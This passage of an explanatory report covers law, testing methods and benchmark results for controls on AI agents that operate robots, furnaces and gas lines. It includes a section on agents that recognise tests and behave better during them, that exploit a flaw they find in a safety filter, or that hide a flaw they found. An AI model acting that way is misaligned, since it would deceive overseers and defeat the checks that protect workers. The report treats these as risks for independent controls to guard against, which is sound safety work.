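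Work on protection against corruption is further along. Manufacturers asked for a delay so that the rules would line up with the EU's separate cybersecurity law, but in April the European Commission said it foresaw no delay. The standard for these rules, EN 50742, was due for publication in October 2026, three months before the rules take effect.

### The United States and China

American federal law puts most of these duties on the employer rather than the manufacturer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. Its general rules require guards on dangerous machines and a way to isolate the power during servicing. Employers must also protect workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but OSHA inspectors can cite such standards as evidence that an industry recognises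 a hazard.

OSHA's rule on highly hazardous chemicals comes closer to controlling an agent's changes. Before changing a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, an employer must consider the effect on safety and authorise the change, unless it is a like-for-like replacement. The rule applies whether or not the change would require a new guard, so it could cover recipes that the EU's definition of substantial modification leaves out. But it covers ammonia only in quantities of at least 10,000 pounds, about 4.5 tonnes, and the workshop has only a cylinder or two. EU workplace law also puts duties on employers, so the two systems differ partly in emphasis.

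China's Work Safety Law also regulates the business that runs the equipment. A company that adopts new technology or equipment has to understand its safety characteristics, take protective measures and train its staff. A 2021 amendment forbids companies to switch off or damage alarms and protective equipment directly related to safety, or to falsify the equipment's data. An owner whose agent disabled a gas alarm could be in breach, though the law was written with human managers in mind. China's national robot standard, GB 11291, adopted the text of earlier editions of ISO 10218.

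### Products and quantities outside the rules

The Machinery Regulation protects people in the "danger zone", the area in or around a machine where their health or safety is at risk. Someone shot in another city with a gun made from the workshop's parts would be outside that zone. The regulation also covers groups of machines that work together as one installation, but it does not limit how many machines a company may build. If the workshop's mechanical arms multiplied to 1,024, each would need a CE mark, but one set of technical documents could cover the whole series.

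Mahler concludes that the Regulation provides a basic level of safety but does not regulate robots comprehensively. It could go further in one respect, because the Commission must consider how many people could be harmed and how reversible the harm would be when it decides which machines need stricter assessment. But this requirement concerns harm from using the machine, so applying it to the machine's products would be a stretch.

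Supporters of the present approach argue that machinery law already covers the dangers of industrial AI and that a second set of rules would add cost but not safety. According to AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026), German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML pushed for the machinery exemption. The argument is fairly strong for injuries near the machine, because a robot arm crushes a person in the same way whether an agent or an engineer wrote its program. The Machinery Regulation also leaves firearms to a separate directive to avoid legislating twice.

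That division of labour works less well when an agent can design and make something new before any person has looked at it. Most product laws rely on a person knowing what they are making and fearing the penalty. The rules on DNA synthesis and 3D printers described earlier instead require a check before production starts, but each covers only one kind of product.

Another approach is to regulate agents by how much they do without people. In 2017, the European Parliament asked for a broad law on "smart robots" and defined autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control. As Mahler recounts, the Commission responded with several narrower laws. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They suggest that an independent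 body could certify the highest level at which an agent may work. RAND's proposed ban on fully autonomous production of hazardous materials would restrict only the top of such a scale.

Levels of this kind would let a regulator ask about the whole chain from order to delivery, which machinery law doesn't do. But autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. An agent that sorts bolts unattended can do little harm, while one that needs a supervisor's approval for every ammonia run can do a great deal if the supervisor approves without reading. A regulator would therefore also have to consider the materials and the quantity when granting a licence. For example, the workshop's agent might be allowed to mill brackets unattended but need a person's approval for each furnace run and each new arm.

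## Testing whether the controls work

A workshop may be safe because its controls work or just because its agent behaves well, so ordinary operation is poor evidence about the controls. Suppose the agent issues 400 commands a day and one in 10,000 would overheat a furnace. The interlock that prevents overheating then has to act about 15 times a year, so a year without an accident shows only that it worked about 15 times. With a better agent, the record would be even less informative because the interlock would rarely have to act. To test the interlock properly, somebody has to deliberately create the danger or a harmless imitation of it.

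### Ways to test a control

A proof test checks an installed device for hidden faults. For the furnace's temperature interlock, a technician puts the sensor in a small calibrated oven, raises the oven past the limit and checks that the heater contactors open. Pressing a test button on the relay is quicker but doesn't test the sensor. The technician should test each device before cleaning or adjusting it, because freeing a sticky valve first would hide the fault. A proof test shows that the device works that day at its present limit, but not that the limit is right. If the technician forgets to put the sensor back, the interlock can't detect the furnace overheating.

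Engineers test how a control handles faults by causing some deliberately. They can cut a sensor wire, hold a contactor shut, or make a reading drift by a degree an hour, then record whether the furnace reaches its safe state and how long it takes. The controller can easily detect a cut wire, but a slow drift is much harder to detect because each reading looks plausible by itself. Combinations of faults soon become too numerous to test. With 40 possible faults, engineers need 40 tests to try each fault alone, 780 to try every pair, and 9,880 to try every group of three.

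Some faults would wreck a real furnace, so engineers test the real safety controller by connecting it to a computer that simulates the furnace, a method called hardware-in-the-loop simulation. The computer produces the electrical signals that the sensors would send and records which valves the controller signals to open. The controller still runs at normal speed, so a 40-hour job takes 40 hours, but a test can begin ten minutes before the fault. At ten minutes each, 3,000 tests take 500 hours, or about three weeks. The results depend on how accurately the computer simulates the furnace. If the simulated ammonia valve always closes on command, the tests won't reveal that the real one sticks.

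A formal proof can cover more cases than anyone could test individually. For example, engineers can use software to prove that no combination of inputs makes a controller open the ammonia valve while the door is open. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. But it assumes that the door switch reads correctly, the valve responds to commands and the chip runs the program as written. Like the proofs for safety controllers described earlier, it covers only the hazards that the engineers wrote down.

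In an adversarial trial, testers get the agent's access and the control's design, and try to defeat the control. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* predicted the outcome of every test script, so that any surprise would stand out. Testers in the workshop should also use the arm, with the furnace cold and no ammonia connected, and phone a technician to ask for a bypass. One success proves that the control has a hole. If they find nothing, the owner learns only that this team found nothing in the time it had. The owner can plant ten holes to check how thorough the team is. If the testers find only six, they are probably missing real ones too.

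### How well agents judge physical danger

Elektroniktidningen reports that the Swedish research institute RISE had AI agents supervise a simulated timber dryer at a sawmill. The agents could diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. During the trial, a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm going off. The magazine doesn't name the models or say how many RISE tested, so the result is hard to compare with others.

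Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says an agent's performance depends entirely on what its tools let it see. RISE is working on adding descriptions to industrial data, such as each sensor's location and reasonable range. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber dryer but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system. These descriptions wouldn't necessarily expose a drifting sensor whose readings stay within the reasonable range, but a second sensor of a different kind probably would.

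Other researchers have built benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts 388 hazards into 161 simulated household tasks and checks for each hazard at the step where it matters. A robot that puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards fails, even though the final scene looks fine. Opening a furnace before flushing out the hydrogen would be a failure for the same reason.

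The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all of them completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. One open model, InternVL3-78B, finished 71% of its tasks but only 32% safely. When models were told to think about hazards first, safety improved by 9.3% on average and task success fell by 9.4%. These are 2025 models, so the scores are out of date, but the method of checking each step is still useful.

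LabSafety Bench (2024) tests knowledge of laboratory safety without a robot. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used a robot's cameras to record scenes for 164 laboratory tasks. Models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, then had to identify the hazards themselves and write a safe plan.

| | Multiple choice | Finding hazards and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% |
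| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% |
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% |

People did nearly as well without a list of answers as with one, but the models did much worse without it. An agent in a laboratory doesn't get such a list. GPT-5.2 helped write the tasks, so its small lead may not mean much.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0, from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), includes a test of whether models respect a particular robot's limits, such as how much force it may use. *ARC* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all had violation rates of at least 30%. A newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with the robotics models described in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether an agent refuses tasks that break a robot's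 limits, stops the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close, avoids attempting tasks the robot can't do, and asks for help when unsure.

Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that, in Google's own comparison, the company's new model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby.

### Current models with and without outside checks

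The newest figures come from *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested current models controlling robot arms directly. It used 92 simulated tasks, each run three times, and 13 tasks on a real arm. Some instructions were harmful in themselves. Other tasks became dangerous because of an obstacle, a sudden event such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket, hostile text in the scene, or something the user had said earlier. People judged each run and counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

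Zhu and colleagues then added three gates, where a separate AI model looks at the camera images and can reject the whole task, a single action, or an operation that may be irreversible. The gate for irreversible operations currently covers only pouring and opening the gripper.

| Model | Harm in simulation | With gates | Harm on the real arm | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
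| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

In one run without gates, GPT-6 Astra took a cup of milk to the correct basket but carried it over a power strip. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) explains more generally that a decision can match the instruction and still be unsafe, because safety also depends on geometry, movement and context.

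The improvement in the table is large, but it doesn't measure the gates alone, because Zhu and colleagues also gave each model the safety policy that the gates apply. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest. For these two models, more than 99.9% of the actions that the later gates approved were safe, partly because the models proposed few unsafe ones. An owner would rather know what share of unsafe actions the gates reject, and the best way to measure that is to send unsafe actions directly to the gates.

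### Why a good score does not replace an outside control

Even the best of these scores falls well short of what engineers expect from a safety device. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of harm in simulation without gates, at 9.1%. If each task counts as one demand, an interlock with that record would only just fall within SIL 1, the least demanding of the safety integrity levels. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* treats the standard that defines those levels as a goal for AI systems. Google DeepMind cautions in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop when a person comes near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

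A score also applies only to one version of a model and one kind of task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that tests of physical safety are still concentrated in simulated households. A good score for handling kitchen knives may be poor evidence that a model can flush a furnace safely. The workshop may also be running a different model by next month.

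Good test scores also don't rule out deliberate harm. A thief who steals the owner's password can misuse an agent that did very well in tests, and an agent with aims of its own has a strong reason to do well in them. An interlock on the ammonia valve protects people in both cases.

Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes how the automation company Yokogawa introduced AI control agents at a Saudi gas plant. Yokogawa trained and tested the agents on a detailed simulator, then introduced them to one section of the process at a time. The plant kept its existing interlocks throughout, so it did not have to rely on the agents for safety. The agents reduced the plant's use of steam and of amine, a chemical that removes acid gases, by 10–15%.

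### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that an interlock's failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the interlock fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. If they repair the fault, they can't count the earlier successes, because those came from a different design.

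The trapped-ion filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts in its test campaign. This shows only that it wrongly rejects fewer than about 0.5% of similar scripts, which could still mean two wrongful refusals a day in a workshop with 400 daily commands.

On the real arm, 13 clean runs put the upper limit on the rate of harmful runs at about 23% (21% by the exact formula). GPT-6 Astra did harm in 15% of its runs without gates, and a robot with that rate would still have an 11% chance of completing 13 clean runs. The combined results for the four models with clean records are more convincing, with 12 harmful runs out of 52 without the gates and none out of 52 with them.

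GPT-6 Astra's 276 clean runs in simulation give an upper limit of 1.1% if the runs are independent. But Zhu and colleagues ran each task three times. If the three runs of a task always turned out the same way, there would in effect be only 92 trials, and the limit would be 3.3%.

A technician can't get 3,000 useful trials by testing one interlock every minute for two days, because corrosion and similar faults take months to develop. Testers have to spread the trials over a long time or over many devices. A manufacturer with 600 identical interlocks in service, each tested once a year, would have 3,000 results after five years. A single workshop will never have that many, so its owner has to rely on the failure rates of parts, as in the earlier calculations for interlocks.

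Somebody also has to decide whether each trial was clean. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that programs for machines are becoming easy to write, while trustworthy evidence about what they do is still hard to get. They cite a test of 13 AI systems that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. If a judge misses 23% of failures, testers need about 3,900 apparently clean trials instead of 3,000.

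The written definition of success can be wrong too. In another analysis that Li and colleagues cite, about a quarter of failed runs involved a success condition that was missing from the instructions or contradicted them.

### Adversaries and agents that recognise tests

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, but an adversary chooses cases that don't. Suppose a filter wrongly approves one furnace program in a million. Testers who try 3,000 programs at random have only a 0.3% chance of finding one of these mistakes. An agent that finds one by studying the filter can submit that program repeatedly, and the filter will fail every time. Ordinary trials can't put an upper bound on the risk from such an agent, but a formal proof can, within its assumptions, and so can a physical limit such as a heater too weak to crack the furnace's bricks.

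The rule also breaks down if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about its behaviour at work, so the upper limit becomes

3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

With 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1% if the agent recognises none of them and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises them all, the trials set no limit. Nobody has a reliable way to measure *r*, the share of trials the agent recognises, because an agent that hides its behaviour may also hide that it has noticed a test.

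Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson expect this to be a serious problem for robots, because a simulated room may look and feel simulated to the model. Realistic trials are slow and expensive, and testers can't ethically stage many of the most dangerous situations. Their claim is a prediction rather than a measurement, and they have an interest in it because they are starting a laboratory that will test real robots. It is still plausible, since language models already show signs of recognising tests.

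Models don't always behave the same way in simulation and on a real robot. Zhu and colleagues found that several models became much more cautious around people on the real arm. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks near people in simulation, but on the real arm neither they nor Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon managed to hand someone a small knife or move a cleaver around a hand. An owner therefore can't assume that a simulated result will carry over, although the difference here was in the safe direction and doesn't show that the models recognised the simulation as a test.

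Testing a control avoids much of this difficulty, because a tester can send the bad command without the agent's help and a relay works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Complicated software offers less assurance, because it can be written to detect a test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had used such software to make its diesel cars run more cleanly during emissions tests. The agent therefore shouldn't write the control's software. It also shouldn't be the only attacker in an adversarial trial, because it could find a flaw and not report it.

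### Judging a whole set of controls

Controls that pass their own tests can still fail together if they depend on the same thing. The owner can list what each control depends on, including sensors, power, networks, passwords and people, and look for anything that appears more than once. If the program check, the supervisor's screen and the interlock all use one temperature sensor, one false reading can cause all three to fail. The owner should then disable each shared item in turn and see which controls still work.

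Controls must also leave the machine useful, since switching a robot off would prevent harm too. Zhu and colleagues tested a commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, that did no harm in 39 simulated runs but completed only 28% of them successfully and safely. But improving safety doesn't always make a machine less useful. When Yang and colleagues improved the translation of laboratory rules into checks, task success rose from 69.7% to 81.2% while unsafe events fell.

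Testers should measure the time to reach a safe state from when the danger begins, not from when the alarm sounds. A controller that reacts in a tenth of a second is little help if its sensor takes half a minute to detect the problem. The trial should also continue until the machine has recovered. *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that resetting a simulated episode doesn't demonstrate physical recovery. In the workshop, a full drill would end only when the furnace is flushed, cold and ready to start again.

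The harm that can occur before the stop may matter more than any of these. Suppose a fitting on the ammonia pipe breaks and releases half a gram a second, raising the concentration in the closed 200-cubic-metre workshop by about 3.5 parts per million (ppm) each second. The gas sensor lags by ten seconds, and the cylinder valve takes two seconds to close. The owner is choosing between a sensitive alarm setting and one that ignores the brief puffs of gas from cylinder changes.

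| | Trips at 35 ppm, immediately | Trips after a minute above 105 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| False trips in a year | 12 | 1 |
| Time from leak to closed valve | 22 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Ammonia released | 11 grams | 51 grams |
| Highest concentration | 77 ppm | 357 ppm |

If each false trip costs £2,000 in spoiled shafts and lost time, the slower setting saves £22,000 a year. But it lets the gas exceed 300 ppm, the immediately dangerous level, while the sensitive setting stops the leak at about a quarter of that. Both settings would pass a test that recorded only whether the valve closed, and the more dangerous one would look better in a comparison of false trips.

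The owner may not have to choose between them. Most of the £2,000 comes from the full shutdown that follows the trip. At 35 ppm, the controller could instead close the ammonia valve, start the fans and feed in nitrogen to keep air out of the furnace. The run could resume if someone with a portable detector confirmed within ten minutes that there was no leak. Otherwise, the full shutdown would begin. A false trip during the day would delay the run by a few minutes, but one at night, with nobody there to check, would still end it.
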